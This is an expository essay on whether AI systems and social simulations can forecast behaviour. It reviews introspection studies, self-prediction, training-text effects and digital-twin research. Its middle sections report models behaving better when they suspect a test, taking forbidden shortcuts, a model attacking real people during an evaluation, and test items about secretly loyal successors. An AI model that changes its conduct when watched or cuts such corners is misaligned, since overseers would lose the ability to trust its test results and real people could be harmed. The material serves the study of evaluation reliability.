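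Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported an injected concept about 20 percent of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. These reports must have depended on the models' activations, because they came before the concept had affected any text the models could have read. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into a model's reply and asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended if he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations.

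Lindsey stresses that failures remain the norm and that the mechanism could be shallow and narrow. Singh and colleagues add that the model's state was unusual in every trial with an injection, so a model that merely registered something odd would score as well as one that detected tampering. They ran further trials that used the prompt, rather than a change to the activations, to push the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. They couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used, which only Anthropic can modify, and those might have done better.

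Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model learns, from examples in its prompt, to predict labels that researchers have derived from its activations. The labels may be predictable from the input, so success does not necessarily show introspection. In one test, the model predicts how strongly it holds a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when its prompt contains the false claim that Rome is. Google's Gemma-3-27B chose the correct label out of three 48 percent of the time. A simple classifier that received only the input representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57 percent of the time.

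They set a further condition for introspection, that the model must represent its own states as its own. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number is too large might be very accurate without representing its states this way. The difference matters to a philosopher of mind, but a forecaster could use the program's report anyway. Lindsey's result is of limited use for forecasting because it concerns the model's current state, and a forecaster needs to know what the model will do later.

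### Predicting habits

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), used nine tests of behaviour and twelve models, counting three large ones twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user objects. A model might, for example, give way on a tenth of law questions and half of history questions. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict such rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means there is no such relation.

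| Information given | Model asked about itself | Same model asked about capable AI agents in general | Outside comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10, from other models' answers about themselves |
| The model's measured record in other situations | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28, from a different model reading the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35, from other models' answers about themselves |
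| Other models' measured behaviour | not applicable | not applicable | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself didn't. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance, and the best predictor in the table doesn't require querying the model. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour. The predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and 0.25 with that of the others.

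Asking models about "you" instead of an AI agent in general did change their answers in one respect, lowering the rates they gave by 15 percentage points where a high rate would be harmful. A forecaster who asks a model how often it will misbehave should therefore expect an answer that is too low and based on poor information.

These results could simply mean that all models behave alike, so none has anything special to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each test was specific to the model. In tests of exam ability it was about 4 percent, so failure there shows little. In some tests of models working as agents under a set of rules, it was about 97 percent, so self-knowledge would be most useful there. But the evidence from those tests is the weakest, because the models saw only the opening situation of a long interaction, which would be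 hard to forecast even with good self-knowledge.

A test of demographic bias is a better case because models differed a great deal and saw the whole question. The correlation was 0.26 whether they were asked about themselves or about AI agents in general. Subtracting what other models' behaviour predicted left a small signal in both this test and the one about abandoning answers. That signal might be self-knowledge, or just a better reading of the questions.

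More capable models did not give clearly better self-reports. On the four tests suitable for the comparison, the correlation for self-reports from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 0.02 higher than for those from smaller models. The uncertainty range runs from 0.12 lower to 0.17 higher, so a modest gain is still possible.

### Training that moves the target

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in the records, but fine-tuning changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training. Their self-prediction did not generally improve in other tests or at other levels of detail.

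This is a fixed-point problem like that of a published forecast. Retraining on fresh records might make the model's predictions and behaviour converge, as it did for the video platform, or it might overshoot, as it did for the navigation app.

### What would help a forecaster to include itself

A language model that correctly predicts its own behavior may be inspecting itself, silently rehearsing the answer, or applying general knowledge about AI systems. The experiments do not rule out any of these explanations. Which one is right would affect how useful self-prediction is to an office whose forecasts depend on its own model.

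General knowledge explains most of what Blandfort and Pawar found. It can help the office forecast an economy in which thousands of firms use AI, because it covers what those systems have in common. But an outsider could supply the same knowledge about the office's own model, and that knowledge leaves out whatever is specific to the model.

A model that predicts its answer by silently rehearsing it, as Binder's models may have done, uses about as much computation as it would to give the answer. Rehearsal can still be useful despite the delay in Wolpert's lemma, because the office can rehearse one decision without simulating the whole world. It could find out in July what its model would advise in December if it didn't retrain the model in the meantime and knew what data the model would receive, but those data are part of what the office is trying to forecast. Blandfort and Pawar met a version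 of this difficulty when they ran models on invented situations similar to the real test. Behaviour in the invented situations had a correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the real test. The correlation was 0.56 in a test of whether agents turn against their operators, so rehearsal sometimes works.

Self-inspection would be the most valuable, because a model could report a tendency without running through every case. Lindsey's experiments come closest to showing self-inspection, but they don't show it for tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is because a property of a single answer is present in the computation that produces it, while no single computation represents how often a model gives way across a thousand conversations. If that is right, a model would have to learn its habits from a record of its behavior, as an outsider does.

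At present, the most practical way for a forecaster to include itself is to keep records of its own conduct and analyse them as it would anyone else's. Maxwell's dualist machine similarly treats data about itself like any other data. In the experiment, a different model analysed the record better than the model that had produced it, but its correlation was only 0.28.

### Text about AI that shapes AI

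During training, language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, and some of that text predicts how AI systems will behave. People can make a forecast about themselves come true by believing it, as depositors do in a bank run. A model might make a forecast about AI systems come true by learning from it how an AI system acts.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learned from about 550 billion *tokens*, or pieces of text. The four models differed only in their text about AI:

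- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text and other standard material.
- The filtered model learned from the same material without most of the documents about AI or about hostile non-human minds.
- The third model learned from the ordinary material plus invented documents about AI systems behaving badly, which made up about 1 percent of the total.
- The fourth had the same amount of extra text about AI systems behaving well.

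The invented documents included research papers, news articles and science fiction. The researchers then posed 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model must design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. A passage in *AI 2027*, the scenario that predicted faster AI progress than has occurred, inspired this question. The researchers wrote extra documents about the situations in 2,671 of the questions and kept the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would spread to situations those documents didn't cover.

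| Model | Bad choices, situations covered by the extra documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI made the models choose worse than the filtered model did. Adding more text about bad behaviour raised the rate of bad choices by only 6 percentage points in the situations it covered, and not at all in others. Adding text about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which spread to the other situations. Perhaps the ordinary text already contained so many stories of dangerous AI that another 1 percent made little difference.

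Developers train a model further before they release it, to make it helpful and stop it from doing harm. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The extra good examples still helped after this training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model made the bad choice 34 percent of the time, and the model with extra good examples made it 9 percent of the time.

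The harm from the extra bad examples did not last. After further training, the model given those examples made better choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later, though other ways of adding the text did cause lasting harm. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training text affects what a model treats as normal behaviour for an AI system. It gives much less support to the claim that every warning about dangerous AI makes AI more dangerous.

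### Whether larger models would react in the same way

All four models were the same size, and far smaller than the leading systems, so the experiment can't show whether the effect grows or shrinks with size. There is reason to expect at least part of it to carry over. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which models resisted further training and drifted back towards earlier tendencies. They also found that adding the good examples only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try the method without restarting that training.

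The later training gives a reason for doubt. Tice and colleagues used public safety data mostly about misuse, such as toxic language and dangerous requests, but their questions were about deception and the pursuit of power. If a company trains its models directly against deception, the earlier text might have less influence. Large models also go through far more of this later training than an experiment on a 6.9-billion-parameter model can imitate.

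A bigger uncertainty is how far the score reflects what a model would do. Choosing between two written options is closer to answering a question about oneself than to acting, and *Strangers to Themselves* found that such answers can correlate poorly with behaviour. A drop in bad choices from 45 to 9 percent on the test doesn't imply the same drop in an agent with access to a company's computers. To find out, a developer could train models of several sizes, each with and without the extra text but otherwise identically, and measure their actions in long tasks.

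### When a system recognises the test

Developers use safety tests to predict how a system will behave in use. They put it in a staged situation and observe what it does. The prediction depends on the system behaving the same way in both settings, and it becomes doubtful if the system can tell a test from real use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic found the model voiced such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

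Suppose a system cheats in 5 percent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 30 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of the tests, they will show it cheating 6 percent of the time. These rates of cheating are invented, and what they imply about real use depends on how suspicious the system is there:

| Share of real tasks in which it suspects a test | Cheating in real use |
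|---|---|
| 96 percent | 6 percent |
| 50 percent | 17.5 percent |
| None | 30 percent |

The test gives the right forecast if the system suspects it is being tested just as often in real use. A high rate of suspicion during the test therefore doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong, but the forecaster also has to know how often the system is suspicious in real use and how much the suspicion changes its behavior.

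A system's suspicion that it is being tested also reduces what a forecaster can learn from a clean record. If a system gets through 1,000 trials without a failure but suspects a test in 960 of them, only 40 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. From those 40, the forecaster can only conclude that the failure rate is below about 7 percent, rather than the 0.3 percent that 1,000 such trials would support.

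A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to separate the two by examining models' internal activity. In one set of tests, this examination linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Counting how often a model mentions a test isn't enough either, because Anthropic had already reported that the earlier Mythos 5 didn't always put such awareness into words.

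*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced the rate only from 57 to 53 percent.

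The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Real tests rarely include such a blunt announcement, and Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the sentence. But peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on a set of tasks with obvious traps, while it seemed to lie, exaggerate and exploit weak grading about as much. Someone who relied only on those tasks would have expected a much more honest model.

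XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about a similar question: why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests. Training may have improved the models, or the models may have recognised the tests. Only the first explanation would justify forecasting better behaviour in use.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Suspecting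 a test may therefore make a model behave worse as well as better, so a forecaster can't correct for it by always adjusting predictions in the same direction. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

If a system recognises tests, developers can observe how it behaves when it suspects one, but they need to know how it behaves the rest of the time. This problem is closer to that of the surgery that never takes place, where nobody can check the forecast of how it would have gone, than to that of the contrarian lamp. Unlike the lamp, the system doesn't need to learn what anyone has predicted, and it may behave in exactly the same way in every test.

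Developers could avoid the problem if a model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, because tests would then predict its behaviour in use. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its published principles, which cheema quotes. But to confirm that a model follows this principle, developers would have to observe it when it doesn't suspect a test, and in AISI's evaluation of Mythos 5.2 that was the case only 4 percent of the time.

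## What present simulations of society include and leave out

Since about 1970, researchers have tried to simulate whole societies as well as economies. Early attempts used equations for quantities such as population and pollution, while many recent ones use language models to simulate individual people. Governments and companies act on some of the results, so it matters whether a simulation includes its own users, what else it represents, and how well it has done in tests.

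### Stocks, flows and The Limits to Growth

Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer who turned to social science, developed a method called *system dynamics*. Its models consist of *stocks*, which are amounts at a given moment, and *flows*, which change them. The water in a bathtub is a stock, and the tap and the drain control the flows. In a *feedback loop*, a stock affects its own flows. For example, a larger population has more births and so grows faster.

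In *Counterintuitive behavior of social systems*, Forrester (1971) expected programmes meant to correct social problems to keep disappointing until people understood social systems much better. One of his models concerned the decline of inner cities. Recht (2026), in *Limits to Simulated Growth*, reports that in this model low-cost housing attracts more people than the job market can support, and the resulting overcrowding drives away richer newcomers.

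Such a verdict depends heavily on one assumption. In an invented example, a city has 100,000 workers and 95,000 jobs, employers add 1,000 jobs a year, and the city builds 2,000 cheap homes a year. If each home attracts one worker from elsewhere, the number of workers without jobs doubles in five years, from 5,000 to 10,000. If the homes go to residents of the city's crowded flats, that number falls to zero over the same period. Recht remarks that a dispassionate observer might say Forrester's simulation matched his politics.

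Forrester then modelled the whole world. In Recht's summary, this model predicted disaster by 2071 unless governments quickly slowed population growth and conserved resources. A team led by Dennis Meadows extended the approach in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold 12 million copies. Their model tracked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. It projected that if growth continued as before, population and industry would decline steeply within about a century. When the team doubled the assumed supply of resources, pollution rather than resource depletion ended growth.

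Economists such as William Nordhaus objected that the world models were based on very little data and left out prices, which rise when a resource becomes scarce and lead people to use less of it or find a substitute. When the magazine Reason reprinted Forrester's paper, an editor added a note to *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems (Part II)* saying that his statements were about the model and "not necessarily" about the real world. Recht writes that the doom of *The Limits to Growth* did not play out, which is true so far, although Forrester's date is still 45 years away.

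### Whether a warning can be scored as a forecast

Meadows and his team wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) to persuade readers to prevent the collapse their model projected. The model did not represent how readers would respond, so the team had to enter any change of policy as a different assumption before a run. Like the Imperial College projection of Covid-19 deaths, the main projection assumed that people would carry on as before, but birth rates have since fallen across most of the world and many governments have limited pollution. If the collapse never comes, people could disagree about whether the model was wrong or the warning worked.

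Part of the model can still be tested. A researcher could enter the world's actual birth rates, investment and pollution controls after 1972, run the original equations, and compare the results for food, industry and resources with the records. This would test the equations without requiring anyone to know how much the book influenced policy. It couldn't test the collapse, because the world didn't follow the scenario in which it occurs.

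The model also influenced its users, whether or not its projections were right. Recht cites the historian Kevin Baker, who argues that designers deliberately made simulations captivating. People who can change the settings and watch how the simulated future changes come to trust what they see. Recht thinks Forrester paid too little attention to this effect, and sees the same attraction in simulations built from language models.

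### A town of 25 agents

In 2023, researchers at Stanford University and Google built Smallville, a virtual town with 25 residents. A language model controlled each resident, using a record of that resident's memories and personality. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026) recounts that when one resident planned a party, the news spread and others rearranged their day to attend, although nobody had scripted this. With no real Smallville for comparison, the experiment could show that the residents behaved believably, but not that they predicted anyone's behaviour.

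Larger artificial societies have the same problem. Huxiu describes Project Sid, in which more than 1,000 agents spent 12 days in Minecraft and developed an economy, laws and religion. Emergence AI built five worlds of ten agents each, running on different language models. Some worlds fell into disorder, and others formed fairly stable governments. A forecaster who used one of these worlds to predict a human society would have to know which language model, if any, resembles people in the relevant way.

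MatrAIx, a project led by researchers at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere, has 8.3 billion invented personas, about one for every person alive. In 400 controlled experiments, its agents kept to their assigned persona 91.5 percent of the time. This figure measures how well the agents follow a description, not how closely they match real people who fit it. An agent can follow the description "a cautious retired teacher" perfectly and still do things that few cautious retired teachers would do.

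### Copies of real people

Researchers need a real person to check a simulated one properly. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues used an AI interviewer to talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave each transcript, along with the person's answers to other survey questions, to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to answer as that person would.

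On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the model gave the same answer as the person 72.8 percent of the time. Given only demographic facts such as age, race and party, it matched 60.4 percent of the time, slightly more than the 59.3 percent it would get by always choosing the most common answer. People repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time two weeks later, so 72.8 percent is fairly close to the best anyone could expect.

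The simulations did much worse on behaviour. In games where participants divided real money, the interviews did not improve accuracy, and guessing the average choice for everybody would have been about as accurate. In five psychology experiments, the simulations ranked the treatments well by size of effect but typically exaggerated the effects by a factor of 4.9.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Columbia University, ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built *digital twins*, or simulated copies, of 1,784 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The team then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies, registered in advance, with 164 outcomes. They measured how closely each twin matched its own human (1 is a perfect match) and the correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' answers.

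| What the model knew about the person | Closeness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra answers improved how well the twins ranked people but did not bring their answers measurably closer to what each person said. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer to a question estimated the human average about as accurately as asking ten people would. Some of the difficulty comes from people rather than language models, since even an ordinary statistical model trained on 650 participants' answers to the same question reached a correlation below 0.29.

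The digital twins were distorted in five ways. They varied too little from one another, relied on demographic stereotypes, and were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated and politically moderate. They also leaned towards certain opinions, such as trust in other people and in technology, and were more rational and better informed than the people they simulated.

In September 2026, Science News reported on a study that found digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are modeled on (Gupta, *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, 2026). This was probably the Columbia study, which had appeared in Science Advances according to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), so this report shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

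Peng's twins resembled a model with no information about the person more than they resembled the person. Park and colleagues reply that their combined simulations matched the person 73 percent of the time and matched the uninformed model 64 percent of the time. The newer language model may explain some of the difference, but the questions probably matter more. Park's team predicted survey attitudes from other survey attitudes, while Peng's team deliberately chose unfamiliar tasks. Both teams found that the simulated people were too rational.

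### Known answers and new ones

A language model may reproduce a result because its training text described it. People tend to stay with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The Columbia twins showed this effect strongly in a famous experiment that their training text probably described, but not in a newly designed one. Even Park's interviews contain the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and give grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

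The HugAgent study, described in Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), tested separately how well models infer a person's current beliefs and how well they predict that person's answers in new hypothetical situations. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about subjects such as health care and public surveillance. The best model was right about current beliefs 77.6 percent of the time, but about answers in new situations only 68.6 percent of the time, compared with 85.7 percent for the people's own consistency. Longer interviews didn't reliably improve predictions for the new situations. To foresee how people will react to an event, a forecaster must judge whether they will change their minds. On health care, GPT-4o got this right only 49 percent of the time, though when it correctly predicted a change, it usually got the direction right.

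Surveys of simulated people have trouble even with present opinion. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's finding that these surveys exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal. A fairer test uses answers that no model can have read. *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026), from the competition SimulacraBench, compares simulated people with unreleased United Nations and World Bank surveys of about 40,000 people in 14 countries. Even these surveys, however, record what people have already said.

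Two companies already sell such simulations. Park and some of his co-authors founded Simile, which investors value at $2 billion. It built 400,000 digital twins for the pharmacy chain CVS to help patients take their medicines as prescribed. Aaru, valued at almost $1 billion, generates simulated populations from public and licensed data. Huxiu reports that Aaru repeated a complex survey by the consultancy EY in one day and closely matched the original results, but got the 2024 US presidential election wrong. Only the election was a real forecast, because people had already answered the EY survey. One call in a close race, right or wrong, is weak evidence of whether the method works.

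### Twelve million households that never meet

The largest of these economic simulations comes from the University of Hong Kong. *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first released in October, uses survey data to create 500 million fictional households, each with 36 characteristics such as income, debt and education. A small model trained on 2.9 million examples makes the households' decisions, and a separate program does the accounts.

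The model matched real households' answers to financial questions 74.6 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common answer to each question matched them 71.8 percent of the time, and several much larger general-purpose models did worse than that.

In the main experiment, 12 million of the households each decided whether to make a large purchase, first with the price and credit limit both set at 20,000 yuan and then with both at 30,000. The higher price and limit raised average spending over the year by 2,887 yuan and the share of households that defaulted by 1.7 percentage points. All 2.4 million households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase in both cases, a result Li and colleagues say needs checking against real demand. In a smaller test in which the price and credit limit also rose by half, spending increased by 17,148 yuan when the input described the household's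 situation in English and by 1,194 yuan when it did so in Chinese.

The 12 million households together spend about 35 billion yuan more, but in the simulation nobody receives that money. Shops don't hire staff, prices don't rise, and banks don't tighten lending after the defaults. Li and colleagues leave changes in employment and asset prices to later work. The experiment simulates 12 million separate households in only four hours on 14 processors, but it leaves out most of the interactions that make them a society.

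### When the users act on the result

Companies already act on simulated customers. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a trial with about 330,000 customers. Offers that the bank personalised with the help of digital twins got more responses than its usual messages. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI or show that the twins were accurate. If the bank updates the twins with those responses, the new data will include behaviour that the twins helped to cause.

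A government creates a harder problem when its policy depends on the simulation. A finance ministry might simulate car buyers every quarter and promise a subsidy for the next quarter whenever it forecasts sales below 90,000. If it publishes a forecast of 95,000, nobody expects a subsidy and 95,000 people buy. If it publishes 80,000, 15,000 of those buyers wait for the subsidy and sales are 80,000. Either forecast would come true once published, so both are fixed points. A perfect simulation of car buyers that left out the ministry couldn't reveal this, because the buyers are reacting to the ministry's rule. This is an extreme case of the Lucas critique, since the policy changes whenever the forecast does.

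A simulation can predict customers correctly and still mislead the rival firms that pay for it. Suppose five manufacturers consult the same simulated customers and learn that 100,000 people would buy a new heater. Each builds a factory to make 100,000, and 400,000 heaters go unsold. To give useful advice, the simulation would have to include the five firms as well. A plan of 20,000 heaters each would be a fixed point, because a firm that expects the others to make 80,000 can sell only 20,000. But any other division of the 100,000 would also be a fixed point, so by choosing one, whoever ran the simulation would in effect be dividing the market among the firms.

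None of the systems described above appears to represent its own users or the effect of its own results, though an unpublished one might. An experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest, although they designed it to test whether knowledge of later events affects a model's decisions. They added a note to the model's input with statistics about how households' spending later changed, similar to a forecast that a household might read. With one model, the note changed 38 of 128 spending decisions. Reversing the note's figures changed only 7, so that model seems to have reacted mostly to the presence of a note rather than its content.

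Simulated people who overreact would also mislead a pollster who used them to correct a forecast for the public's reaction. Suppose a candidate would get 52 percent of the vote without a poll, and gains 0.14 points for each point above 50 that a published poll gives them, about the effect in Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment on policies. A pollster who makes no correction and publishes 52 will miss by 0.3 points. If the pollster instead corrects the forecast with a simulation that exaggerates the reaction fivefold, they will publish 56.7 and the candidate will get 52.9, a miss of 3.7 points.

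### Running scenarios for stated policies

Most users run the simulation once for each policy they might choose, so they don't have to predict their own decisions. Meadows's team did this, as did Li and colleagues with the two credit limits. Each run forecasts what would happen under one policy, but the forecast can still be wrong if publishing the scenarios affects behaviour other than by changing which policy is chosen, as when car buyers wait for a subsidy.

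A model can be the best available at predicting how much people spend and still give an implausible estimate of what a policy would change. This matters because people often trust the difference between two scenarios more than either scenario alone, on the grounds that an error affecting both equally cancels out. In another experiment, Li and colleagues simulated 1,060 Chinese households around an income tax cut in 2018 and compared the results with recorded spending. One model had the smallest average error per household of all the simulated decision rules they tested, although its average forecast was 19.7 percent too low. When they ran it with and without the tax cut, the households that gained 221 yuan on average spent 904 yuan less with the cut than without it.

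The experiments by Park and colleagues suggest the opposite, since their simulations ranked the effects of different treatments well but got their sizes wrong. Five experiments are weak support for using simulations to rank policies. A ministry could test its own simulation on past policies that took effect in some regions before others, provided that the results weren't in the model's training data.
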